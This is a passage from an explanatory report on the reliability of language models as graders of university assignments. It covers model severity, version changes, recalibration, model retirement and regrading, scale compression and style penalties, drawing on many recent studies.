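Two trained people had marked each of the English essays. Their average marks differed by about 1% of the scale, while the averages of the 11 models spanned 15–33%. Eleven markers will usually span a wider range than two, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The models' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the two people's. All 11 models marked more harshly than the people on all four sets of English essays.

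A model's severity also depends on the task. Rewording the Portuguese rubric barely changed the ranking of models by severity, but rewording the English one changed it considerably. Asking for a single overall score on the Brazilian essays instead of five separate ones changed some models' severity by up to 0.8 standard deviations of the human marks. A correction for severity measured on one assignment may therefore be wrong for the next.

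### New versions of the same model

Sunkavalli also compared five older models with their successors on the Brazilian essays. All five changes were larger than chance could explain.

| Change of model | Change in the average mark, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
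| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The direction of change was unpredictable even within one model family, since Sonnet's marks became more generous with version 4.5 and much harsher with version 4.6. All the models ran on Amazon's Bedrock platform, whose software may also differ between versions, so the figures describe the service a customer gets and may not show the effect of the model alone.

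Two of the pre-registered predictions failed. Sunkavalli expected updates to change severity but not agreement with human markers, yet agreement, measured by QWK, also changed in four of the five cases. A university that monitors QWK would probably notice a large shift, although QWK would not show whether marks had gone up or down. Sunkavalli also expected that correcting for severity would change which models agreed best with human markers. The largest such reversal was 0.029 on the QWK scale, well below the 0.107 that chance could produce, though the test could not have detected small reversals.

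Sunkavalli compared models and people on the same essays and found no good evidence that the models were more prone to the halo effect, in which a general impression influences the separate scores for each criterion. Models had at first seemed at least as prone to it as people.

The 12 models in the audit are no longer the newest, but more recent versions differ at least as much. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had 20 models review papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. In a sample of about two dozen papers, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, rated 82% good enough to accept, while Opus 5.5, released in September, accepted 12%. On 183 randomly drawn papers, Opus 5.5's acceptance rate was 52 percentage points lower, and it accepted no paper that Opus 4.6 had rejected. The acceptance rate fell by 53 points between two Gemini models on 60 randomly drawn papers.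 OpenAI's models were harsh in every version.

Telling the models what distribution to aim for did not help. When the prompt stated that about 30% of submissions are accepted, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 still accepted 12%. Some of Corsi and colleagues' 27 prompts gave the model the usual spread of marks, but a lecturer who does this can't assume that the model's marks will follow it.

The newer version gives lower ratings partly because it finds more faults. After Guo had the reviews rewritten in neutral language, those by Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper and those by Opus 4.6 listed 12. Another model checked the weaknesses against the papers and found that the text supported 83% of those from Opus 5.5 and 87% of those from Opus 4.6. The newer reviews were about as accurate, but they supported a lower rating. Essay marks could fall in the same way if a new model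 notices more errors while the department's standard stays the same.

The two Opus versions still ranked papers fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.73, but rankings are not always this stable between versions. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied updates to three open models that scored research proposals. Qwen became more lenient. Gemma became stricter on specially constructed test cases, but less clearly so on real proposals. Mistral became slightly more lenient on average, but its other changes mattered more. About 93% of its scores were the same number, and 59% of its selections for the top 30% of proposals changed with the version.

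### Recalibration on human-marked work

A lecturer can measure a model's severity by having it grade work that people have already marked. If its marks are 12 too low on average, the lecturer adds 12 to everybody's mark. Sunkavalli tried this correction with 10, 30 and 100 of the Brazilian essays. With 10, the models' average root-mean-square error on other essays fell from 191 points to 167. With 30 and 100, it fell only slightly further, to 162 and 160.

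The improvement stops because the correction moves all marks by the same amount and leaves the model's ranking of the essays unchanged. The square of the total (root-mean-square) error equals the square of the average error plus the square of the error left after a perfect correction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a total error of 243 points and marked 189 points too low on average, so a perfect correction would leave an error of √(243² − 189²), or about 153 points. Llama 3.3 had a total error of 183 points and an average error of 30, so a perfect correction would leave about 181.

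After correction, the harshest of the 12 models would therefore become the most accurate, and Llama 3.3, one of the two whose marks were closest to the human average, would become the least accurate. The human marks had a standard deviation of about 180 points, so a marker that gave every essay the average human mark would do as well as the corrected Llama 3.3. Errors in the human marks inflate all these figures, but the comparison still holds because they affect the constant marker as well.

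Correction also leaves many pass or fail decisions wrong. With the pass mark at 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays, judged by the human marks. Correction with 100 essays reduced this to 10%, but the model then wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of its decisions were still wrong. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the models is fit to make pass or fail decisions without human help.

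Recalibration works better for keeping the class average steady when the model changes. Without it, moving from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 would make a class appear 133 points worse. Correcting each version separately with 100 essays brought this false difference to within about 13 points of zero in 95% of trials.

A university can detect a change between versions with fewer essays if both versions grade the same ones. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point shift between the Opus versions took about 100. If the difference between two versions varies from essay to essay with a standard deviation of 47 points, the lowest that Sunkavalli measured, the average difference over 20 essays has a standard error of 47/√20, or about 10.5 points. A 19-point shift is less than two standard errors, so it is easy to miss. With 100 essays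 the standard error falls to 4.7 points, and the same shift is about four standard errors. To make this comparison, the university needs to test the new version before the old one disappears, or to have kept the old version's marks.

### When the choice of model hardly matters

Lin (2026) found in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* that the choice of model made almost no difference to scores. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams and then graded all the answers. Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, and the choice of grader explained 0.2%. In Sunkavalli's audit, the choice of model explained 16.7%.

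These percentages are not directly comparable, because the grader's share shrinks when the answers differ more in quality. Even so, severity varied much less among Lin's graders than among Sunkavalli's models. Lin added six graders based on the more powerful GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and the average marks of all 12 were within 4.4 marks out of 100 of each other, whereas Sunkavalli's models were up to 22 apart.

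The official answer explains much of this. When Lin removed the detailed criteria from the rubric on 12 of the questions but kept the official answer, the graders agreed as well as before. Their intraclass correlation, here a measure of how consistently they give the same answer the same score, was 0.880 with the criteria and 0.888 without. When Lin removed the official answer too, it fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7.4 marks out of 100. The graders' scores still separated good answers from bad on a maths question, where they could work out the answer themselves. On questions that they could check only against the official answer, the gap in marks between good and bad answers shrank to about a third of its previous size.

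The same study gives little reassurance about essays. Whatever guidance the graders had, they gave essays by different models marks within four out of 100 of each other. No human marked the essays, so there is no way to know whether they were equally good or the graders could not tell them apart. In either case, graders who give every essay the same mark will agree with each other. The answers were also mostly strong, averaging about 87% of the available marks, which left less room for graders to disagree about how much to deduct.

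At KAUST, models marked differently even though they all had a reference solution and a detailed rubric. With the default wording of the instructions, the open models' average error on the computer vision exam ranged from 7.35 points too low to 1.68 points too high, out of 35. Among the commercial models, GPT-5.4 marked 4.45 points too low on average, while Gemini 3 Flash's average error was close to zero.

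A reference solution shows only one of the many ways to write a correct program. Habibullah and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B often took marks off for harmless differences from the reference solution, such as changed variable names. But without the solution, Google's inexpensive Flash-Lite went from marking 1.8 points too low to marking 3.3 points too high.

Lin's result therefore seems to apply to short questions where grading mainly means comparing the answer with an official one. For these, an inexpensive model may do as well as a powerful one. For long pieces of code, lecturers need to test the model they plan to use on the exam itself. Essays rarely have an official answer, so Sunkavalli's finding that models differ widely in severity is a better guide for them. The age of Sunkavalli's models does not explain why the two results differ, since Guo found large differences between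 models at least as new as Lin's on work that also has no official answer.

### Regrading a script a year later

A student may appeal months after an exam, when the model that marked it may no longer be available. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped working on Anthropic's own platforms on 30 November 2026, 14 months after its release. OpenAI will shut down the four models that Hajizada and colleagues tested on machine-learning homework: GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini on 11 December 2026, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027. A university that had used these models for marking could not repeat the grading in spring 2027 unless it had arranged special access.

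OpenAI says it gives at least six months' notice before retiring most models, though this can be as little as two weeks for previews, and its own list shows only three months for GPT-4.1. Customers who use a model only occasionally can lose access earlier. Under the rules in AWS's *Model lifecycle*, which cover models launched on Bedrock since 7 September 2026, a customer who goes 15 days without using a model that is due for retirement may lose access to it. This could affect universities, which mark in bursts with gaps much longer than 15 days.

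During Sunkavalli's audit, between the grading of the Portuguese and the English essays, the provider classed Claude Sonnet 4 as a "legacy" model and cut off access for accounts like Sunkavalli's. Sunkavalli discovered this when all 12 requests to Sonnet 4 failed during a regular check in which every model graded the same 12 essays.

A university needs to keep more than the student's file and the model's name to regrade a script, or at least to show how it was marked.

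| What to keep | Why |
|---|---|
| The full prompt, including the rubric and any official answer | One sentence about partial credit can turn a pass into a zero |
| The student's work as the model received it | The KAUST software removed all charts and program output before grading |
| Anything else in the conversation or batch, in order | Other students' work can change the mark |
| The model's full dated name, the platform and the date of grading | Different versions can differ by more than ten marks out of 100 |
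| All settings and any instructions that the software adds | Replacing the standard instructions in Anthropic's coding program cut Opus 4.6's acceptances from 82% to 57% in Guo's test |
| The complete reply and the mark from every run | The reply survives when the model does not |
| A set of human-marked scripts with the model's marks for them | The university can use them to recalibrate a successor |

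Even a dated version name may not guarantee the same model. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment that used one dated version of GPT-4o to evaluate AI agents. The effect under study appeared in all eight runs in May 2026 and in none of the eight in June, which the paper attributes to an unannounced update. This is a single case on a task unrelated to grading university work, and nobody outside OpenAI could check the explanation. Settings can also disappear. The newest version of Anthropic's programming interface, dated 21 October 2026, rejects the temperature setting for every model.

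A university that runs an open model on its own machines can avoid most of this by keeping the model's files and the software that runs it, whether or not it has fine-tuned the model. Fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's models stop working when the original model does. From 6 January 2027, customers will also be unable to create new ones through the company's self-service platform.

If the old model is no longer available, a recalibrated successor can restore the class average but can't reproduce one student's mark. In Sunkavalli's comparisons, the difference between two versions' marks varied from essay to essay with a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points, or roughly five to ten marks out of 100. Changing every mark by the same amount does not reduce that variation. A student who appealed could gain or lose a degree class on that essay only because the model had changed. An appeal therefore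 needs either the original model or a person who re-marks the essay with the full record.

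## Systematic errors in marks that repeat reliably

Statisticians call an error a bias if it keeps the same direction across repeated measurements. A grader can be biased in this sense without treating any group of students worse than another. Grading the work again won't expose the error, because the new mark will be off in the same direction.

Severity is one such bias. Another is scale compression, or marking weak work too high and strong work too low, so that marks cluster towards the middle. These errors tend to cancel out in the class average, so a lecturer who checks only the average can miss them.

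### Stable marks, modest agreement

Corsi and colleagues found both errors when they tested three models on 761 assessed assignments by UK psychology students: 133 exam essays from Cambridge, 456 pieces of coursework from Manchester Metropolitan University and 172 from Nottingham. They used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash in March 2026, and all three companies have since released newer models. The researchers tried 27 prompts on a fifth of the work, chose the one with the smallest root-mean-square error for each model, and then tested the models on the other 608 assignments.

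The marks hardly changed when a model graded the same assignment again. Each model graded 165 of the assignments five times, and the intraclass correlation between runs was 0.968 for GPT-5.4, 0.998 for Claude and 0.999 for Gemini. Even so, 13% of the assignments changed degree class at least once with GPT-5.4.

Agreement with the universities' own marks was much lower.

| University | Assignments tested | Highest QWK | Same degree class as the human mark | Models' root-mean-square error | Error if every script got the average mark |
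|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 106 | 0.616 | 55–62% | 7.3–8.2 | 9.0 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 364 | 0.345 | 34–37% | 10.6–10.9 | 11.2 |
| Nottingham | 138 | 0.420 | 48–57% | 6.7–7.6 | 7.0 |

Averaging the three models gave the highest QWK at each university, but the best single model was never more than about 0.01 behind. At Nottingham, GPT-5.4 and Claude made larger errors than giving every student the class average would have. They still ranked the scripts better than chance, with rank correlations of 0.43 and 0.46.

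GPT-5.4 had the highest QWK of the three models at Cambridge and the lowest at the other two universities, so a department choosing a model from Cambridge's results could have picked the worst one for its own students. The mix of grades accounts for only about an eighth of the difference in mean absolute error between Cambridge and Manchester Metropolitan. Even on work that lecturers had given marks in the 60s, the models' combined mark was off by 5.4 marks at Manchester Metropolitan and 2.4 at Cambridge. The rest of the difference could come from the assignments, the students' writing or the human marking, but the study can't separate these causes.

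### Weak work marked up, strong work marked down

All three models compressed the scale at all three universities.

| Mark from the lecturer | Average error of the machine marks |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 and above | −11.9 |

A straight line fitted to predict the models' combined marks from the lecturer's has a slope of 0.27. If the lecturer gives two essays 58 and 68, the line predicts marks of about 59 and 62 from the models, so a gap of ten marks shrinks to 2.7. An essay would need about 97 from the lecturer for the line to predict a First from the models. Some essays get higher marks from the models than the line predicts, and some get lower.

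Some of this flattening would appear even with a perfect grader. Essays with very high marks have, on average, been marked somewhat generously, so their true quality is lower than their marks. If human marks contain independent random errors, the slope of a perfect grader's marks against human marks would equal the correlation between two human markers, which was 0.47 to 0.93 in Dracup's study. The observed slope of 0.27 is below that range, so the models probably do compress the scale, but their true errors at the two ends are smaller than the measured errors of nearly 12 marks.

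Instructions did little to help. One prompt warned that LLM graders tend to give too many marks near the middle of the scale, and told the model to use the full scale where the work justified it. This improved none of the three models and made Claude slightly less accurate. Stating the usual spread of grades reduced Claude's and Gemini's average error by about half a mark. Providing the university's full rubric made no difference to Claude or GPT-5.4 and increased Gemini's average error by 1.26 marks.

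The way the researchers chose prompts may have added to the compression. They kept the prompts that produced the smallest errors, and a grader can keep its errors small by giving marks near the average, as the constant marker does.

### What averaging and rescaling could repair

Averaging three graders' marks helps to the extent that the graders make different errors. If their errors are equally large and correlate at r, the average has an error √((1 + 2r)/3) times as large as one grader's. Averaging therefore reduces the error by 42% when the graders' errors are unrelated (r = 0), but by only 3% when r = 0.9.

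Corsi and colleagues measured correlations of 0.90 to 0.93 between the models' errors. The single models had root-mean-square errors of 9.5 to 9.6 marks across all the test assignments, and their average had an error of 9.3, as the formula predicts. All three models erred in the same direction on 63.4% of assignments, compared with the 18.8% expected if their errors were unrelated. Averaging still protected against choosing the worst model for a particular university.

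The human marks could explain part of this shared error. If a lecturer gives an essay ten marks too many, three accurate models will all appear to mark it too low. The researchers tried to allow for this by holding the human mark constant, and the errors still correlated at 0.74 to 0.78. But essays with the same human mark can differ in quality, and accurate models would agree about which were better.

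The researchers also worked out two corrections on the first fifth of the assignments and applied them to the rest. Adding 3.9 marks to each of Claude's marks reduced its MAE from 7.39 to 6.71 and raised its QWK from 0.393 to 0.459. GPT-5.4 improved less, and Gemini, which was already close to the human average, did not reliably improve.

The second correction also stretched the marks away from the middle until they were as spread out as the human ones, which took a factor of 1.4 to 2.1 for the models' combined mark. Claude's QWK rose further, to 0.491, but its MAE rose to 7.58, worse than with no correction.

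Stretching the marks restores their spread across the class, but it can't separate essays that the model gave the same mark. Suppose Claude gives three essays 57 each, and lecturers give them 53, 58 and 62. Claude's errors are 4, 1 and 5 marks. Doubling every mark's distance from 61 turns all three marks into 53, and the errors become 0, 5 and 9.

The models' confidence ratings could not show which marks needed correcting either. Claude gave the same rating, 62 out of 100, in 56% of its replies, and GPT-5.4's errors were slightly larger when its rating was higher.

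### Marks that follow the surface of the writing

To find out what the models were rewarding, Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each assignment, including its length, range of vocabulary, sentence structure and spelling errors. Human marks correlated reliably with five features, while the models' combined marks correlated with 20. The researchers then condensed the features into six groups. These groups and the university together explained 11.1% of the variation in human marks and 32–37% of the variation in each model's marks.

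Random error in the human marks accounts for some of this difference, because no feature of the text can predict it. If two human markers correlated at only 0.47, the features and the university would explain about 24% of the variation in true quality (0.111/0.47), which is still less than for any of the models.

Length, density of information and a rich vocabulary predicted both human and machine marks. Complex sentences predicted higher marks from every model but had no detectable relationship with the lecturers' marks. At Cambridge and Manchester Metropolitan, most of the 33 features correlated more strongly with machine marks than with human ones, but at Nottingham only 14 did.

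These are correlations, so they don't prove that a model gave an essay more marks because of its long sentences. Students who write complex sentences may also make better arguments that the lecturers overlooked. An experiment to test the cause would have to change the wording and keep the content the same.

The study covers only one discipline in one country. Each script had a single human mark, and the prompt included no marked examples. Other researchers have tested different subjects and given models marked examples.

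### Why AI looks generous in one study and harsh in another

The findings of the study behind Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) are more complicated than the headline. In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT mark 50 first-year bioscience essays from a UK university, using two models (GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant) and four ways of prompting. One lecturer had marked each essay on seven criteria, and the overall marks averaged 66.1.

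ChatGPT's average was significantly higher than the lecturers' in six of the eight combinations, about the same in one, and lower in the other. The lowest and highest averages both came from GPT-5.1 marking the same essays with the same rubric. Its average was 3.6 marks below the lecturers' when it was given only the rubric and the essay, and 7.3 above when the essays followed one another in the same chat. Kay and colleagues could not explain this rise of nearly 11 marks, but the City University of Hong Kong test also found that earlier work in a conversation changes the marks.

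All eight combinations compressed the range of marks. In the researchers' statistical model, ChatGPT gave about 16 marks more than the lecturer to essays the lecturer had marked at 50, and about 13 fewer to essays marked at 80. "AI marks higher" is therefore misleading for the strongest students. The title of Cardiff University's announcement, *GenAI cannot accurately mark essays in Higher Education* (2026), is closer to the main result.

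Compression alone can make the same grader look generous in one class and harsh in another. The line fitted to the psychology marks predicts that a class with a human average of 50 would get about seven marks too many, and a class with an average of 70 about seven too few. The line is only a rough guide, since it predicts that the models would mark Cambridge's work about 5.6 marks too low, but their combined mark was 2.5 too low. The models had been told Cambridge's usual spread of grades, which may have reduced the error.

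Models pull marks towards a middle value, which also depends on the model and the task. Claude Opus 4.6 was the harshest of the three on psychology assignments but was lenient towards conference papers in Guo's test. Han and Zheng (2026) found that the grader AutoMarkGPT generally gave higher scores than human raters.

Finally, human markers may be more generous than the models. Jukiewicz (2025), in *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment*, compared 18 models with teachers on 6,081 answers from an introductory programming course. Each answer could earn 0, 0.5 or 1 point. The teachers averaged 0.73 and the models between 0.29 and 0.61, so every model was stricter. GPT-5 gave zero to nearly half of the answers, whereas the teachers gave zero to about 18%.

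The prompt may have contributed to this. The models had to grade each answer as correct, almost correct or incorrect, but the prompt did not include the course's definitions of these grades. The teachers used "almost correct" for programs that worked in some cases but not others, which a model could reasonably call incorrect.

### What marked examples change

Physicists at Durham University tested whether examples of marked work could bring a model's marks closer to those of human markers (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*). They used 55 scripts, each with five essays of about 300 words on topics such as interpretations of quantum mechanics. Students wrote some of the scripts and AI systems wrote others. Five people marked every script, and so did GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and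 Gemini 3 Pro.

Without examples, the models gave an average mark of 52.4, compared with 66.3 from the human markers. The models' marks also had a larger standard deviation, 11.0 against 6.1, but much of that spread may come from differences between the five models pooled in the figure. The models differed greatly in severity, and their mean absolute error ranged from 9.6 marks for Grok to 25.1 for Gemini. The larger spread therefore doesn't rule out compression within each model's marks.

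The researchers then added five scripts with their human marks, chosen to range from weak to strong. The models' average mark rose to 64.0, their standard deviation fell to 4.3, and the MAE of the five models' combined mark fell from 13.4 to 3.2. Two human markers differed by 6.8 on average, so a lecturer might conclude that the models now marked better than people.

The rank correlation between the combined machine mark and the average human mark was 0.09 without the examples and 0.03 with them, and neither is distinguishable from zero. The models had learned from the examples where marks usually fall, but had not got better at judging which scripts deserved which marks. Giving every script the same average mark would have produced a mean absolute error (MAE) of about 2.3, by a rough estimate from the spread of the human marks.

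This doesn't prove that the models are bad at judging essays, because the human markers hardly agreed on which scripts were better. Their rankings correlated with each other at only 0.05 on average, so no grader could have shown much skill when measured against them.

In the bioscience study too, ChatGPT still averaged 2 to 5 marks too high and compressed the scale when Kay and colleagues gave it examples with human marks, with or without the lecturers' feedback. They suggest the rubric may be part of the cause, because its levels may differ only by words such as "good", "excellent" and "outstanding". Experienced lecturers have learned to tell these levels apart, but a model may not have.

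Giving the model an unsuitable example can make its marks less accurate. In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses*, Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026) had GPT-4o mark handwritten answers to a physics exam problem. Four instructors gave one student an average of 14.5 out of 20. GPT-4o gave that student between 9 and 13 on average when it had only the rubric, and between 3 and 6 when it also had one example answer with full marks. The model may have treated the perfect answer as the standard for earning any credit, though the experiment did not test this.

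### Questions with an answer to check against

Models usually agree better with people when an answer is either right or wrong. Yeadon and colleagues, the Durham physicists, also had the five models mark answers to 1,151 questions from school exams and textbooks. The models' rank correlations with the human marks were 0.72 to 0.85 without the official answers and 0.82 to 0.89 with them. On 771 university exam questions, for which the models had no official answers, the correlations were 0.61 to 0.69. Older GPT models had written all of the answers being marked, and the physicists regard the results as an upper limit on what to expect with real students.

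A definite answer helps only if it is correct. When the researchers replaced the official answers with wrong ones, for instance by changing a sign or multiplying by ten, the combined mark's average error rose from 8% of the available marks to 32%. One typing error in a lecturer's answer sheet could therefore make the best students lose marks.

Models can rank work much as human markers do even when a task has no single right answer, as long as the marking criteria are clear. Three of the models also marked 1,400 graphs from a physics laboratory course on a scale of 0 to 5, based on features such as sensible axes, labels and units. Their rank correlations with the human marks were 0.84 to 0.91.

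*Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (Poličar, Curk and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models graded short written answers in a bioinformatics course at the University of Ljubljana. The prompt contained the correct answer, a list of criteria and up to ten marked examples. GPT-4o and four larger versions of Llama 3 matched the teaching assistants' decisions on 85–90% of the criteria. The smallest Llama matched 75%.

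Those percentages overstate how well the grader performed. Students earned about 83% of the available marks on the average question, so a grader that accepted every answer would have matched many of the decisions. The researchers had also used the same 670 answers to improve the wording of the criteria, checking each revision with GPT-4o, which made the test easier than one on new answers would have been.

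On the physics exam problem, GPT-4o performed about as well as another instructor. In the first round, which covered ten answers, the four instructors' combined marks had a reliability (intraclass correlation) of 0.88. Adding GPT-4o as a fifth marker raised it to 0.89, and adding an equally good fifth instructor would have raised it to about 0.90.

Tang and colleagues found the best agreement on very strong and very weak answers and the worst in the middle, the reverse of the pattern for essays. A complete solution to a physics problem is easy to recognise and gets full marks, while a half-finished one requires a judgement about partial credit. The instructors also disagreed about the middle answers, but only three instructors took part in that round, so the difference is uncertain.

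Agreement with human markers is less predictable for code. The best set-ups at KAUST were closer to human markers than the markers were to each other, whereas none of the 18 models Jukiewicz tested in a programming course had an intraclass correlation above 0.47 with the teachers. The KAUST prompts included a detailed rubric and a reference solution, while Jukiewicz's models had to work out their own solution. The studies also used different models and marking scales, so the prompts may not be the only reason for the difference.

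### When several models agree

A lecturer who checks one model's mark against two others should gain less confidence from their agreement if the models make related mistakes, as they did on the psychology assignments. The models agreed with each other most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with the lecturers. This comparison alone is weak evidence of related mistakes, because the work at Manchester Metropolitan varied more in quality, which makes any set of markers look more consistent with each other.

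In a stronger test, from the programming course, Jukiewicz treated the most common grade among the 18 models as correct and measured each model's agreement with it. Twelve models now had an intraclass correlation above 0.8. Claude 3.5 Haiku had agreed best with the teachers but came second to last on this measure, so a university that chose its grader by agreement with other models would have rejected it.

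When most models disagree with the teachers, the models could still be right. Jukiewicz points out that teachers may be tired, inattentive or too lenient, but also that models that share a weakness will repeat the same mistake. Graders can rarely settle such a dispute over essays or partial credit, but they can over physics calculations.

One question in the Durham study asked for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. The answer being graded was about 4.2 million newtons, which is the force from the water alone. The correct figure is about 28 million, because the air above the pool also presses down. All five models gave the wrong answer full marks. Another question asked how much longer a 100-metre football pitch is than a 100-yard one. The official answer was 9.4 yards, and all five models gave zero to an answer of 9.361, which is the same figure before rounding.

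All five models rarely made the same extreme error. Of 1,151 answers, 13 received zero from the human markers but full marks from all five models when the models had no official answers, and nine received full marks from the human markers but zero from all five models. With the official answers, the first number fell to two but the second rose to 12. A model can use the correct figure to spot a wrong answer that looks plausible, but it can also reject a right answer because it differs in form from the official one.

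Disagreement between models can be more useful than agreement. On the school and textbook questions, the 20% of answers on which the five models disagreed most accounted for 59% of the total error in their combined mark. If models disagree about a question with one right answer, at least one of them must be wrong, so a lecturer knows which answers to check. On the essays, however, the scripts with the most disagreement had slightly smaller errors than the rest. A lecturer who checked those scripts first would have found fewer mistakes than one who chose scripts at random.

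## Penalties for the way an answer is written

At three UK universities, answers with more complex sentences tended to get higher machine marks, but this is only a correlation. Rewording answers without changing their content can show whether the wording itself affects marks. If only content should count, any marks lost for wording are a style penalty.

### The rewriting test

A researcher rewrites an answer to make the same points in different words, then sends both versions to the grader separately. Subtracting one mark from the other removes the effect of everything the versions share, such as the difficulty of the question. Because marks can vary between identical runs, the researcher averages the difference over many pairs.

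Measuring a

 penalty for writing style is hard because it requires changing how an answer is written without changing anything else. *Inside the Scorer* (2026), a study of how models score essays, used Llama 3.3 to add spelling and punctuation errors to a learner's essay without changing the grammar. The model turned "tours" into "tuors" as intended, but it also removed capital letters at the start of sentences. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), software altered short answers in several ways. Paraphrasing hardly reduced the accuracy of the marks, while replacing words with synonyms reduced it most. Because a synonym can change what an answer means, a lower mark may not be a penalty for style.

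### Informal essays and broken grammar

In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote 60 correct answers: 20 to maths questions, 20 to Python programming tasks and 20 to essay questions on social topics. They then rewrote each answer three times, once with grammar and spelling errors, once in an informal style ("boom x = 4"), and once with phrasing typical of non-native speakers ("2x is becoming 8"), for a total of 180 new versions.

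Two open models marked everything on a scale of 1 to 10. They were prompted to judge only the content ("Do NOT penalize for grammar, spelling, punctuation, or writing style.") and not to penalize informal language, but the essays still lost marks.

| Change to the essay | Average loss, Llama 3.3 70B | Average loss, Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
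| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |

Llama's deductions for informal language were very uniform. Because both models gave only whole marks, the average and spread of those deductions imply that at least 16 of the 20 essays lost exactly two points.

Maths and programming answers lost little. Only one of the 12 comparisons in those subjects was statistically significant, a loss of 0.40 points for non-native phrasing in maths with Qwen. If style had no effect, there would still be about a one in five chance of at least one result that strong among 12 independent comparisons.

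The rewriting may partly explain the difference between subjects, because informal language can make an argument less precise but leaves an equation unchanged. The researchers wrote all the answers and set the reference marks themselves, and no independent marker checked that the informal essays were as well argued as the originals. The study also has no human marks for the rewritten versions, so it can't show whether lecturers given the same instructions would have ignored the style.

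Jadhav and colleagues conclude that instructions cannot fully override the bias. Their results show that this instruction did not remove the penalty, but it may have reduced it. Without the instruction, informal essays might have lost four points, or the same 1.90. To find out, the researchers would have needed to grade the same answers without it.

### Newer models and real students

A newer system using GPT-5 models coped much better with bad spelling than Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, which both date from 2024. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, altered 545 real answers by 318 students in a test of skills such as teamwork. The answers averaged 54 words and explained how the student would handle a situation, for example a quarrel between the leaders of a group project. The system scored them from 1 to 5, and writing quality was not supposed to affect the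 score.

Random changes to 30% of the characters made the answers barely legible, but the average score fell only from 3.11 to 2.98. At 40%, it fell to 2.24. Walsh and Ivan also had a model rewrite the answers in simpler or more complex language. The change at each step was small, and they regard the effect as negligible, but the average rose by a third of a point, from 2.89 for the simplest versions to 3.22 for the most complex. The simplest versions were also about 12 words shorter than the originals, so they may have lost some content.

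The system's design probably helped. Its language models check an answer for particular behaviours, and a separate formula, fitted to human ratings, turns the findings into a score. A chatbot that reads an essay and gives a mark doesn't separate these steps. Walsh and Ivan work for the company that runs the test. Their result shows that developers can build a grader with little style penalty, but it doesn't show that a lecturer's own prompt will achieve this.

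The most recent rewriting test, in *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), used research papers instead of student work. Claude Opus 5 rewrote 504 conference papers, and six other models reviewed the results. One pair of versions, both free of grammatical errors, differed in whether the phrasing was typical of native or non-native writers. None of the six models significantly preferred either version. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, rated the native version higher for 19% of papers and the non-native version higher for 21%.

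Confident wording had a much larger effect. When the two versions differed in how firmly they stated their claims, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the confident version higher for 40% of papers and the cautious one higher for 6%. It would have accepted 21% of the papers only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the cautious one. All six models tended to favor the confident version.

Most of this seems to be a penalty for caution. The cautious versions scored below the original papers with all six models, while the confident versions scored significantly above them with only two. The cautious versions were also unusually hesitant, with 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words against 1.5 in the originals. A hedge can change a claim as well as its tone, since "the drug appears to reduce pain" is a weaker claim than "the drug reduces pain". But if the evidence is weak, the hedged sentence is better,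 and a grader that marks it down would penalize a student for being careful.

*LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) compared model and human scores on more than 5,000 real essays by school pupils and by undergraduates learning English. The models, which ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 mini, tended to give lower scores than people did to longer essays with minor language errors. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) likewise reports that open models were often harsher than human raters on grammar and conventions. Most of the rubrics in these data sets cover language, so the lower scores reflect a difference in how heavily models and people penalised errors, rather than style penalties in the strict sense.

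### When wording is part of what is assessed

A deduction for style is unfair only if the lecturer did not set out to assess style. Spelling was irrelevant to Walsh and Ivan's test of teamwork, but it would matter in a test of written English. In Estonia's final-year school essay exam, described in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), 20 of the 60 points are for spelling and grammar, 10 for style and 25 for content, so a grader that ignored language would mark the essays incorrectly.

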